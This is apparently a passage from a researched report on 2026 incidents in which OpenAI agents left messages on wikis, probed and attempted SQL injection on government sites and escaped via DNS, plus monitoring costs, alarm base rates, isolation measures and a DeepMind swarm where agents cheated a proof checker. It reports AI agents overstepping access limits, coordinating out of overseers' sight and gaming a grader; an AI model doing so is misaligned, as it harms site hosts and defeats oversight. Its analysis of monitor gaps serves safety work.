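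The first scan that the team is fairly confident about dates from 6 March, more than six weeks before the earliest file known to OpenAI in its package store. An agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally put a small program in a web address. Thousands of scans from mid-April onwards used the same technique.

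In May and June, agents that couldn't get data by normal means tried to exploit weaknesses in three sites: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics service Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. The attempts were few and crude, and Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any worked. As on the German wiki, the agents appear to have been looking up ordinary facts.

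The team suggests that the agents may have learned to do this over several rounds of training. In November they seem only to have looked things up, by March they were finding ways around limits, and by May they were attempting break-ins. This would fit OpenAI's view that training reinforced unauthorised communication in the package store. But the November scans may have come from different agents, and harder tasks could produce the same pattern without learning. The team says the evidence is consistent with its explanation but doesn't prove it.

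A second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages on request. On 17 June agents used it to send more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site. One was a basic attempt at SQL injection, which means adding database commands to a request in the hope that the server will run them. It failed, and the department said it had seen no effect on its services.

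Agents also used other government sites aggressively, though without trying to hack them. These included sites run by the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, and agencies in five states. Some of this activity broke the sites' rules. In the two sets of records, Cable and colleagues found no case of agents obtaining information that wasn't already public.

The Australian government had evidence beyond public records. On 23 September, the day the first Transluce report came out, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government website in June. The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* reported that the agent had accessed public and non-public data from the Department of Health's website. Transluce thinks this incident probably overlaps with the one it found, in which case outsiders had seen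 only the failed attempts and not the successful one.

Outsiders can only search the records that remain available to them. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining the public evidence for the security company Asymmetric Security. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, they concluded that nobody could use public information alone to rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible.

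### Whose agents were they?

To work out who ran the agents, investigators relied mainly on names, network addresses and shared tasks, none of which is conclusive by itself.

Some of the posts were signed with OpenAI's name, and more than 10,000 of the requests to the Department of Education carried a tag beginning with "oai". Anyone could have written the signatures and tags, but most of the traces date from before September, when hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew about the affair. A hoaxer would have had to write thousands of posts on obscure sites and then tell nobody. This argument doesn't apply to traces from after 4 September, when the posts were available to copy, including the latest urlquery traffic, from 16 September.

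SiliconANGLE reported that about 98.5% of the edits on the German wiki came from addresses in Microsoft's cloud service. The visits from OpenAI's own network were much better evidence.

Shared tasks can link activity on two sites. If agents on a wiki and agents on a text-sharing site are both stuck on the same obscure question about Iowa, they probably have the same list of questions. A shared question doesn't necessarily identify the developer, though. The requests to the Department of Education match a question in DeepSearchQA, a test of web research published by Google. The question is which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to students who reported race-related harassment or bullying. Developers other than Google can use the test too, so the match is better evidence of what the agents were doing than of who ran them.

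The more elaborate urlquery traffic collapsed on the same day that the agents stopped editing the German wiki. This timing is harder to fake, and it suggests that the same company was running both.

The strength of the evidence varies a lot between sites:

| Trace | Main evidence | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Names, addresses, visits from OpenAI's network | OpenAI confirmed it |
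| Australian health institute | Same targets, tactics and timing as the wiki agents | Strong; OpenAI acknowledged involvement in the incident Albanese announced |
| Data USA | Same targets, tactics and timing as the wiki agents | Strong |
| US Department of Education | "oai" tags, timing | Fairly strong |
| University of New Mexico | Similar methods | Likely, but Transluce did not link it directly |
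| Library and Archives Canada | Similar methods and timing | Transluce does not confidently attribute it |
| Most of the Swarmchasers' sites | Matching names and phrases | Unconfirmed |

In the Canadian case, the archive recorded 899 requests connected with divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of those requests contained an attack. The agents behaved much like OpenAI's, but another developer's agents might well do the same under a similar task and restrictions.

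### Other developers' agents

None of these searches firmly tied a trace on a public site to a developer other than OpenAI. This is only weak evidence that other companies' agents behave better, because most of the searchers started with text from OpenAI's agents and looked for similar text.

The clearest evidence about a developer other than OpenAI comes from a cybersecurity challenge set by AISI. Scientific American reported that agents built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned actions on the open internet during the challenge. Most of the behaviour came from an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5, while one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple of such actions. AISI described possibly deceptive behaviour and a level of severity it had not anticipated. Attribution was easy because AISI knew which models it was testing. The result shows that the problem isn't confined to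 OpenAI, but not how often either company's agents do this in ordinary use.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident on 5 September, the day after the Nightingale report. It said it had historically treated misalignment, behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intend, as "largely a research question" for its research publications. It had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it quickly because the attack affected the security of two companies. The wiki posts looked to OpenAI like more of the behaviour it had already described in research on its coding agents and in its safety notes for GPT-5.6. It conceded that the distinction between misalignment research and security incidents was becoming harder to maintain, and promised a framework for reporting such cases.

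This defence has some merit, since OpenAI had written publicly about similar behaviour, and neither it nor the rest of the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment that wasn't a security breach. But that explains only why OpenAI didn't tell the public, not why it didn't tell the wiki's host. Someone who looks after a small website would not learn from a research publication that a company's agents were filling the site with posts.

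Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the Nightingale report, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the incident immediately and should report future ones faster and in much more detail. Nolan noted concern that outsiders, rather than the companies, were revealing the full scale of the problem.

Some of OpenAI's notices came soon after reporters' questions. A few hours after Reuters presented its findings to OpenAI, Leitner received an unsigned email about the incident, which he said fell "considerably short" of what he had expected. The University of Toronto said OpenAI had been in touch shortly after the article appeared. OpenAI may have been about to write to both anyway, since it had said days earlier that it was still notifying those less seriously affected.

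In the same article, OpenAI said that its wider review had so far found nothing as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. That may still have been true after Albanese's announcement, because the Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents. But the statement gave other organisations little reason to check their own systems.

On 25 September OpenAI published the results of a further internal review. *OpenAI Says Its Agents Interacted in 'Unexpected Ways' With Government Sites* (Ruskin, 2026) reports that the sites OpenAI named included two belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and one tied to Census Bureau data. The same day, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the attempt to hack the Department of Education's website. Transluce also alerted the department that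 day, five days before publishing its own account.

By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). It was searching about 50 petabytes of data to find out what else the agents had done. This search was much larger than any volunteer could carry out and used records that only OpenAI had, but it came months after most of the known activity.

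### Late, and with a clue

The outside searches also came late. The Nightingale report came out 103 days after the agents' first successful post on the German wiki. Transluce published its first findings 201 days after the 6 March scan, and it alerted the Department of Education 100 days after the attempted attack. By then, most of the activity the searchers found had already stopped, so they could describe it and warn the hosts but could not prevent it.

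Outsiders took so long to find the traces because they had no reason to look and didn't know what to look for. The difficulty of searching contributed little to the delay. Once Wiedermann-Möller had examples of the agents' writing, finding more sites took only hours. Once the Hugging Face attack was public, outsiders could investigate it, and Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* pieced together previously unknown details from public evidence.

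The Nightingale search is the best evidence that outsiders could have found the traces sooner. It required only a suspicion that agents might write to sites they were only supposed to read, not knowledge of the agents' names or phrases. Someone with that suspicion could have run the same search in June, when the wiki was busiest. But it is only one success, and nobody has published how many similar searches found nothing.

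Finding a trace earlier would not always have helped. A urlquery user who had noticed the odd request for Thai statistics in March might have guessed that a program was behind it, and could have reported it to urlquery, which might have blocked the requests. But the posts that later connected this sort of traffic to OpenAI didn't exist yet, so the user would have had no good reason to contact OpenAI.

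Outsiders also seem to have found only a minority of the organisations involved. Von Arx's tally had reached 23 sites on 9 September, and Transluce later added some government agencies, while OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations. Sites and organisations aren't the same thing, and some of the notices may have concerned trivial activity. But many of the notified organisations probably could not have found out about the agents through any public search and had to wait for OpenAI to tell them.

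## What watching costs

The search of agents' records that led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations is the most expensive known search of its kind. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) put the cost at more than $500,000 a day for roughly 7,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 processors, the chips that run large AI models. That is about $3 per chip per hour, so the figure probably covers little besides computing and excludes the salaries of the people who check the results.

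### Fifty petabytes of old records

OpenAI's review of its agents' activity costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The company is working back month by month through about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records, looking for cases where its models changed websites or did something involving passwords, API access or other credentials. AI systems pick out possible cases, and human investigators examine the evidence. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier said the work could take months. The company plans to add more computing power. At $500,000 a day, a hundred days of review would cost $50 million.

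OpenAI calculated that if the archive were all plain English, one person reading 240 words a minute without sleeping would need 66 million years to get through it. Much of it presumably isn't, but the comparison helps show what the review can and cannot be doing. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Fifty petabytes of English would be about 12.5 quadrillion tokens. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, having a capable model read all of it once would cost more than $60 billion. Spending $50 million on the same amount of text comes to less than half a cent per million tokens.

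So OpenAI can't be reading the whole archive carefully. Most of it must be getting a cursory scan or no look at all, and what the review finds depends heavily on that first filter. If an agent changed a website in a way the filter doesn't recognise, no investigator will see the case.

Human review is also slow, but only compared with a machine. On 29 September OpenAI discovered that in June its agents had accessed non-public historical bushfire data on a New South Wales government website. It reviewed the case for 48 hours before telling the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency. Before that review, the evidence had sat unread for about three months. Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, attributes the late notice to the amount of data.

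### Checking during the run

OpenAI hasn't published a comparison between the cost of searching old records and the cost of checking agents as they work. The figures it has published don't show whether searching costs more.

The best figure for live monitoring comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the agents it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

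At that point OpenAI required the system for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It also required monitoring of all other tool use by Astra, a stronger model then in development. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company would not bill customers for the extra computing. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its total computing the system covers, so outsiders can't convert the 20% into dollars.

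As a rough comparison, if monitoring takes a fifth as much computing as the agents do, the 7,000 processors in the review could instead monitor agents running on 35,000 similar processors. At the same ratio, $500,000 a day would cover monitoring for $2.5 million a day of agents' computing. That may be most of the computing OpenAI's research agents use or only a small part of it.

A later search has some advantages over live monitoring, which costs money for every run it covers, even though nearly all of those runs are harmless. Investigators know what kind of trouble they are looking for and can skip records where it could not have happened. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched millions of old runs and found patterns it hadn't thought to look for at the time.

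The detectors in OpenAI's first stage need the model's internal activity, which normally disappears once the model has produced its next token. Anyone searching later must either run the old text through the model again or do without those detectors. They must also work out which website an agent reached and whose password it used, months after the event, when the website's own logs may be gone. By then it is too late to stop what the agent did. A dollar spent on a later search therefore probably buys less safety, but there isn't good evidence that searching later costs more per record.

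The 20% also omits some costs. In earlier research on monitoring chains of thought, OpenAI found that reading a model's reasoning worked substantially better than looking only at its actions and final answers in almost every setting it studied. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. However, the smaller model then needs more computing to do the same job. A developer who chose it because it is easier to monitor would pay for oversight through the agent's running costs, which the monitoring budget would not include.

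The 20% also excludes staff time. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines include a section on investigating misalignment incidents. Both the documentation and the investigations take staff time, and the company has not put a price on either.

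### Reading 18,000 posts

The next three calculations are illustrative and use round numbers, some of them invented. They separate the cost of reading messages from the cost of finding them and the cost of judging what a monitor flags.

If the roughly 18,000 posts in the Nightingale report average 300 tokens each, they total 5.4 million tokens. A model could read them all for $27 at $5 per million tokens. Writing a 20-token verdict on each post would add $9, assuming output costs $25 per million tokens. At OpenAI's figure of 240 words a minute, a person would need about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, to read the same posts.

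The prices are assumptions, but even at ten times these prices the whole job would cost $360, so expense cannot explain why so few people read the German wiki in June.

Agents' transcripts are much longer than their posts. Suppose a developer launches 30,000 agents on a test and each produces 200,000 tokens of reasoning and actions. Reading all 6 billion tokens once, at the same price, would cost $30,000. The cost would add up if the developer did this for every test, which is a good reason to run cheap detectors first and save the stronger models for whatever they flag. Even so, OpenAI spends that much about every hour and a half on the review of its old records.

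### Finding the right site

Suppose agents make 13,000 edits to a wiki, and each edit independently has a 0.1% chance of being seen by someone who would recognise it. The chance that all 13,000 go unnoticed is 0.999^13,000, or about two in a million, so at least one will almost certainly be noticed.

This is far too optimistic, because the edits don't have independent chances of being noticed. They are all on one site, so anyone who doesn't look at that site misses all of them. If watchers cover only 1% of the sites where agents might write, and pick those sites without knowing where the agents are, the chance of noticing is at most 1%, however many edits the agents leave.

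Using more sites raises the agents' risk of discovery. If they used 23 sites, the number in Von Arx's tally, the chance that at least one fell within the watched 1% would be 1 − 0.99^23, or about 21%. With 100 sites it would be about 63%. The risk of discovery is probably lower than these figures, because most of the smaller sites held only a few posts, which a watcher could easily mistake for spam, as the German wiki's moderator did at first.

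The best way to improve these odds is to know which sites to check. Suppose there are a million quiet websites and a team has time to check 10,000 of them. If it chooses at random, it covers 1%. If it first works out, much as the Nightingale Collective did, that the agents' restrictions would let them write to only 20,000 of those sites, the same 10,000 checks cover half of the places where the agents could be.

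A host can monitor a site with less effort by counting edits. On the little-used German wiki, the rush in June would have triggered a script that emailed the owner after 50 edits in a single day, without any person or machine having to read them. The email would have shown only that something odd was happening, but on such a quiet site that was reason enough to look.

Finding the place is much easier for a developer. Its agents' requests pass through systems it controls, so it can list every site they contacted without searching the web. It still has to decide which runs to monitor. In July, OpenAI had left the hacking tests out of its monitoring, so it had no coverage of the runs that mattered most, however good its monitors were elsewhere.

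### Judging ten thousand alarms

Once a monitor covers every run, somebody has to review its alarms. Suppose a developer's agents make 10 million runs a day and 100 of those runs involve something seriously wrong. If the monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the good ones, it will raise about 10,090 alarms a day, of which 90 are real. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 840 hours, a full day's work for 105 people.

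A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds excellent, yet more than 99% of the alarms are false. There are simply so many more good runs than bad ones. If *p* is the share of runs that are bad, *d* the share of bad runs the monitor catches and *f* the share of good runs it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here *p* is one in 100,000. For half the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall to about one in 111,000, roughly as rare as the bad runs. Catching more of the bad runs hardly helps, because even a monitor that caught all 100 would have a precision of about 1%.

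In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise attacks does. He considered a computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. A detector that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one record in 100,000 would still produce ten false alarms a day, so a third of its alarms would be false.

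The usual remedy is to have a second, more careful monitor check the first one's alarms. The table shows the results if the second monitor keeps 90% of the real alarms. It also shows a less sensitive monitor that catches only a tenth of the bad runs but hardly ever flags a good one.

| Set-up | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
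| Second filter keeps 1% of false alarms | 81 | 100 | 45% | 15 hours |
| Second filter keeps 10% of false alarms | 81 | 1,000 | 7% | 90 hours |
| One less sensitive monitor | 10 | 100 | 9% | 9 hours |

The second filter can cut the work from 841 hours to 15 while missing nine more cases, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first monitor. Two language models trained on similar text may well flag the same harmless things, in which case the third row is more accurate. OpenAI's staged system should do better than two copies of one model, because its first stage checks the model's internal activity and its later stages check reasoning and actions. OpenAI has not published the size of the improvement.

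#### Reviewers miss rare things

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every real case they see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, partly because they gave up looking sooner. People also miss more as they tire. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, volunteers watched a pointer for occasional double jumps and missed more of them after the first half hour.

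Reading transcripts differs from inspecting luggage, so these rates may not carry over. If they did, the second filter would help more than the table shows. With one monitor, about one alarm in a hundred is real, so reviewers might miss 30% of the 90 real cases and catch 63. With the better second filter, nearly half the alarms are real, so reviewers might miss only 7% of the 81 remaining real cases and catch 75. The developer would catch twelve more real cases even though the filter discards nine.

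#### Groups of agents are easier to catch

The insensitive monitor in the table can be a good choice against a swarm, even though it misses 90 bad runs out of 100. If all 100 belong to one swarm, the developer needs to catch only one of them to find the rest. If each run has an independent 10% chance of being caught, the probability of missing every one is about three in 100,000. Such a monitor would suit cases like the package store message board, where hundreds of agents were posting openly within days.

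This approach would be a poor way to catch a single agent acting alone. It also relies on the monitor's mistakes being independent, but agents in a swarm often copy each other's wording, so a monitor that doesn't understand one of their messages may not understand any of them. A developer therefore also needs a sensitive monitor for lone agents, and has to accept the extra alarms.

#### What OpenAI has published about alarms

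OpenAI's coding product has a feature called "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the Hugging Face attack. The filters OpenAI uses to block dangerous hacking requests from customers would also have flagged the model's responses in ExploitGym as unsafe.

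Neither result includes a false-alarm rate. The filter result is nearly meaningless without one, because any agent that takes a hacking test properly should set off a filter that looks for hacking. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents in July and the filter flagged them all, at most 6% of its alarms would have been for the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board.

OpenAI's rules for responding to alarms suggest how many it can handle. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors find something concerning. For the most serious kind, it pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the 181 alarms a day in the table's second row all went to those teams and each took the full half hour, staff would be handling about four at any moment, day and night.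 Unless OpenAI has a very large team on call, it must be reserving pages for a small fraction of what its monitors flag. Each false page may also stop useful work, and a count of reviewers' hours doesn't include that loss.

### The costs of not watching

When a developer doesn't watch its agents, other people bear much of the cost. The German wiki's moderator spent tens of hours deleting pages. Fifty hours of that work, valued at $30 an hour, would come to $1,500, about forty times the $36 it would have cost to have a model read and judge every post. That check would have done the most good if OpenAI had run it, because only OpenAI could stop the agents.

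Agents caused more trouble for larger hosts. According to Bot Mutiny, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, believes OpenAI's agents made unapproved edits to its wikis and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts. It also thinks their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. During the July attack, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. By contrast, the few edits on a small site like the Massachusetts teacher's chemistry wiki probably caused nobody any trouble until reporters and researchers turned up.

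Governments have had extra work too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the government told its departments and agencies to take stock of their ageing computer systems. It had learned of the June breach almost three months late. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI apologised on 29 September and accepted that it should have done more to notify the government promptly once it had discovered the breaches. Better monitoring would therefore have removed only part of the delay, because the rest came after OpenAI had discovered them.

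OpenAI's notices also create work. The company has said that "we err on the side of notification" when its models' activity exposes a possible weakness, even if it can't tell whether the information was meant to be public. That is the right policy for recipients, who would rather know, but they have to work out whether each notice points to a real weakness. If 100 organisations each spent 40 hours checking their systems, that would take about two years of one person's work, and some of them would find nothing wrong.

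OpenAI itself has lost money and time. In early August, Forlini (2026) described the Hugging Face breach as a public relations crisis costing the company millions, and that was before the review of old records reached $500,000 a day. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though much of the cost and delay came from isolating its systems, which it would probably have had to do anyway.

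Even with these costs, monitoring everything may not pay for itself. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of computing, the $50 million spent on a review would cover monitoring for $250 million worth of agents' computing. If OpenAI runs more than that between serious incidents, constant monitoring costs it more than an occasional review. The case for monitoring then depends on the other costs of an incident, many of which fall on people outside the company, and on the chance of a much worse incident. Forlini raised the possibility of agents exploiting weaknesses at a bank or a hospital. Nobody can reliably estimate that risk, but even a small one could outweigh the extra cost of monitoring.

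### Which cost dominates

The main difficulty for volunteers, journalists and researchers is finding the channel. Reading the German wiki would have cost them a few dozen dollars, but they would first have needed a reason to visit it.

A developer's largest expense is probably monitoring the runs. In the example with 10 million runs a day, 840 hours of review at $100 an hour would cost $84,000 a day. Monitoring at 20% of the cost of the runs would exceed that if the average run cost more than about four cents, and an agent that works for an hour or more costs far more. A good second filter would cut the cost of reviewers' time to about $1,500 a day, which would widen the gap.

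A developer can solve the reading problem by buying more computing, but not the problem of judgement. For judgement, it needs people who understand what the agents were supposed to be doing, see few enough alarms to take each one seriously, and have the authority to stop an expensive run. Reducing the number of alarms is only part of the answer, since OpenAI's responders correctly traced the alert of 27 June and still let the run continue.

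## Closing the channels, providing official ones, and the risk of hiding

Between August and December 2026, AI developers pursued two responses to agents' improvised message boards. OpenAI mostly tried to remove the places where its agents could leave messages, and to watch the agents more closely everywhere else. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued for giving agents official places to talk, where people can check what they write. The objection to both is that agents may learn to hide from whoever reads their messages.

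### Cutting agents off from the internet

Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it restart. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August that a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to upgraded environments, and that safety and alignment research would move first.

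OpenAI designed the new environments assuming that any single part might fail. Risky code runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the code away from the real one underneath. One set of network controls surrounds the virtual machine, and an independent set surrounds the whole cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach. This last measure deals most directly with the package store.

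At first, OpenAI still allowed some web access. The riskiest work could use only a service that stored copies of web content, while other research could fetch live pages with case-by-case permission. By the autumn the company had restricted access further, and it published the resulting policy on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the policy, OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no internet connection. It considers this the responsible approach because developers can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm.

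An incident on 20 September shows why OpenAI wanted stricter limits. During a training task that involved searching, an agent found a mistake in the settings of DNS, which translates website names into numeric addresses, and used the mistake to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

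The main advantage of closing a channel is that it works even if nobody is reading it. If the agents had been unable to submit edits to the German wiki, the moderator would have had nothing to delete, whether or not OpenAI was paying attention. Closing channels also protects hosts, who have no say in how a developer trains its agents.

Agents have repeatedly found openings that OpenAI didn't know about. In July they got out through the package store and in September through the DNS, which both existed for ordinary technical reasons. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models attack the barriers continually. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, lists what these models found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication across isolated tasks. It is much better for testers to find such gaps than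 for agents in training to do so, and OpenAI presumably fixed the ones it knew about. But the communication across isolated tasks suggests that a message board could have formed even in the stronger environment. Agents that share any service they can alter may be able to leave messages in it, and giving every agent its own copy of everything would be expensive.

The isolation also ends once a model leaves the research stage. Before a public release, OpenAI's staff start using the model for real work, with access to the internet and the company's Slack, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before granting this access, it tests the model's alignment, partly by replaying records of past coding work. It then relies more on that alignment and on monitoring. But agents can leave things for each other in a company chat system or a shared code base, so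 OpenAI closes channels while it knows least about a model and later opens others. A model trained offline may also have had little practice at behaving well on the live web.

### Watching more runs and stopping them sooner

OpenAI's monitoring missed the July tests because nobody had switched it on for them. By November the company was monitoring everything its frontier models did in research and internal use. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also revising its Preparedness Framework, its rules for models with dangerous abilities.

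OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI checks its monitors by testing them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and by auditing its current internal traffic. The audits matter more than the recorded incidents, because OpenAI had July's events in mind when it improved the monitors.

OpenAI's new escalation rules more directly address the problem of 27 June, when staff identified the message board and let the run continue, which wider coverage would not have solved. Under OpenAI's August plan, staff would have to escalate unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, among other behaviours. The plan also called for clearer rules about which teams must respond and who may stop a run or approve a restart. Under such rules, a responder who found a message board would no longer have to judge alone whether it mattered. By November, any employee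 could propose an incident for public disclosure, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group would settle disagreements. These changes are sensible, but they leave OpenAI to judge its own conduct.

Stopping a run used to be slow too. On 19 July, responders took about five and a half hours to begin. On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping AI work, according to its *Safety* news page. Once somebody gives the order, the affected models stop producing output within 35 seconds. Control Room stops them through the shared systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build an off switch into an experiment. Most of the delay comes from waiting for a stored permission to expire, and OpenAI is trying to cut the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, frontier research models also stop.

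How much this helps depends on why earlier stops took so long. Control Room would have saved nearly all of the two and a half hours on 20 September if staff spent that time trying to shut the job down, but very little if they spent it deciding what to do. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when a model reaches the internet, but a person presumably still has to decide whether to stop one when an agent merely leaves a note for another inside the research environment. OpenAI wrote in August that it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdowns for severe problems.

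### DeepMind's swarm of mathematicians

Agents often have good reasons to communicate, so a developer could instead give them an official channel and read it. Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026) has the most detailed evidence of what might happen. Clark describes the experiment, as does The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

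The researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate. They asked 100 agents, all running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical statements. Some were simple, some were difficult classical theorems, and some were open conjectures. Each agent had its own isolated computing environment and a mathematical persona. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

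They had three ways to communicate:

- a public bulletin board
- private messages
- a shared library, where the system automatically published every accepted proof

A fourth channel let the agents report bugs or grievances to the organisers. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt to get around the checker would earn no credit. Once an agent's proof of a problem was accepted, no other agent could claim that problem.

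The run began at 11:18 UTC, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then, while working around a fault in the automatic grader, an agent called prover-theta noticed that it could change what the symbols in a statement meant without changing the statement. A student could do the same by redefining "prime" to mean any whole number before proving that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Prover-theta saved the trick in its memory as a breakthrough for future runs.

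Over the next 27 minutes the agents "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The method spread mostly through the library. Agents browsing it for good techniques found false proofs that the grader had accepted, figured out how they worked and copied the method into their notes.

The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the trick |
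| Converts | 5% | Refused or hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and raised the alarm |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed the trick |

Of the 100 agents, 38 knew about the trick. Of those, 24 refused to use it and 14 cheated, a better record than the headline suggests. One agent that turned to cheating had watched others cheat without consequence and concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Others gave as their reason that cheats had claimed problems they themselves were still trying to solve honestly.

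The library was open to all 62 unaware agents, so they could have seen the false proofs too. Most were busy with hard problems that disappeared before they finished. The library was therefore partly an unwatched channel among the agents themselves.

#### Complaints that nobody read in time

Among the whistleblowers, Prover-beta examined the library, told three other agents that they had been cheated, and announced that it would stop proving theorems until somebody restored the integrity of the contest. Prover-rho confirmed that the trick worked but declined to use it, then posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed technical fixes.

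Nobody monitored the feedback channel during the run, so the researchers read the agents' formal complaints only afterwards. The agents also had no way to dispute a false proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. So even an official channel built for reporting problems to people failed the third condition for oversight when it could have helped.

A monitored feedback channel would improve oversight with little effort. Complaints are likely to be far fewer than ordinary messages, and an agent that files one has already partly identified the problem. Some complaints would be mistaken or malicious, so a person or another program would still have to check them. But if one of the 24 whistleblowers had been able to page an organiser, the organiser might have stopped the contest while honest agents still had problems left to solve.

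The same applies to a change OpenAI is making in training. It now wants agents with a broken or impossible task to ask for clarification or stop safely, and it is expanding the use of graders that reward them for doing so. That might have helped in May, when an agent with a missing protein file left a note for other agents instead. But if tens of thousands of agents are running and nobody answers their requests, a stuck agent gains little by asking, although it can still stop.

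#### The case for auditable channels

The DeepMind researchers don't think a better grader would have been enough. They expect developers who patch each flaw to be in a race against agents that are faster and more persistent. They recommend rules, penalties that increase with each offence and ways to settle disputes, drawing on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. They also want developers to provide "explicit, transparent, and auditable" means of communication, so that people and other agents can check what is going on.

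The argument is appealing because the channels that spread the trick also let the whistleblowers find and expose it. Something similar happened on OpenAI's July message board. One agent asked the others to approve or veto an email to a dataset's owner, and another told it not to send the email. Some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Anyone reading the board would have seen agents explaining what was wrong with the plan.

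But messages from other agents also made individual agents less cautious. In July, one agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which would make both official and unofficial channels safer.

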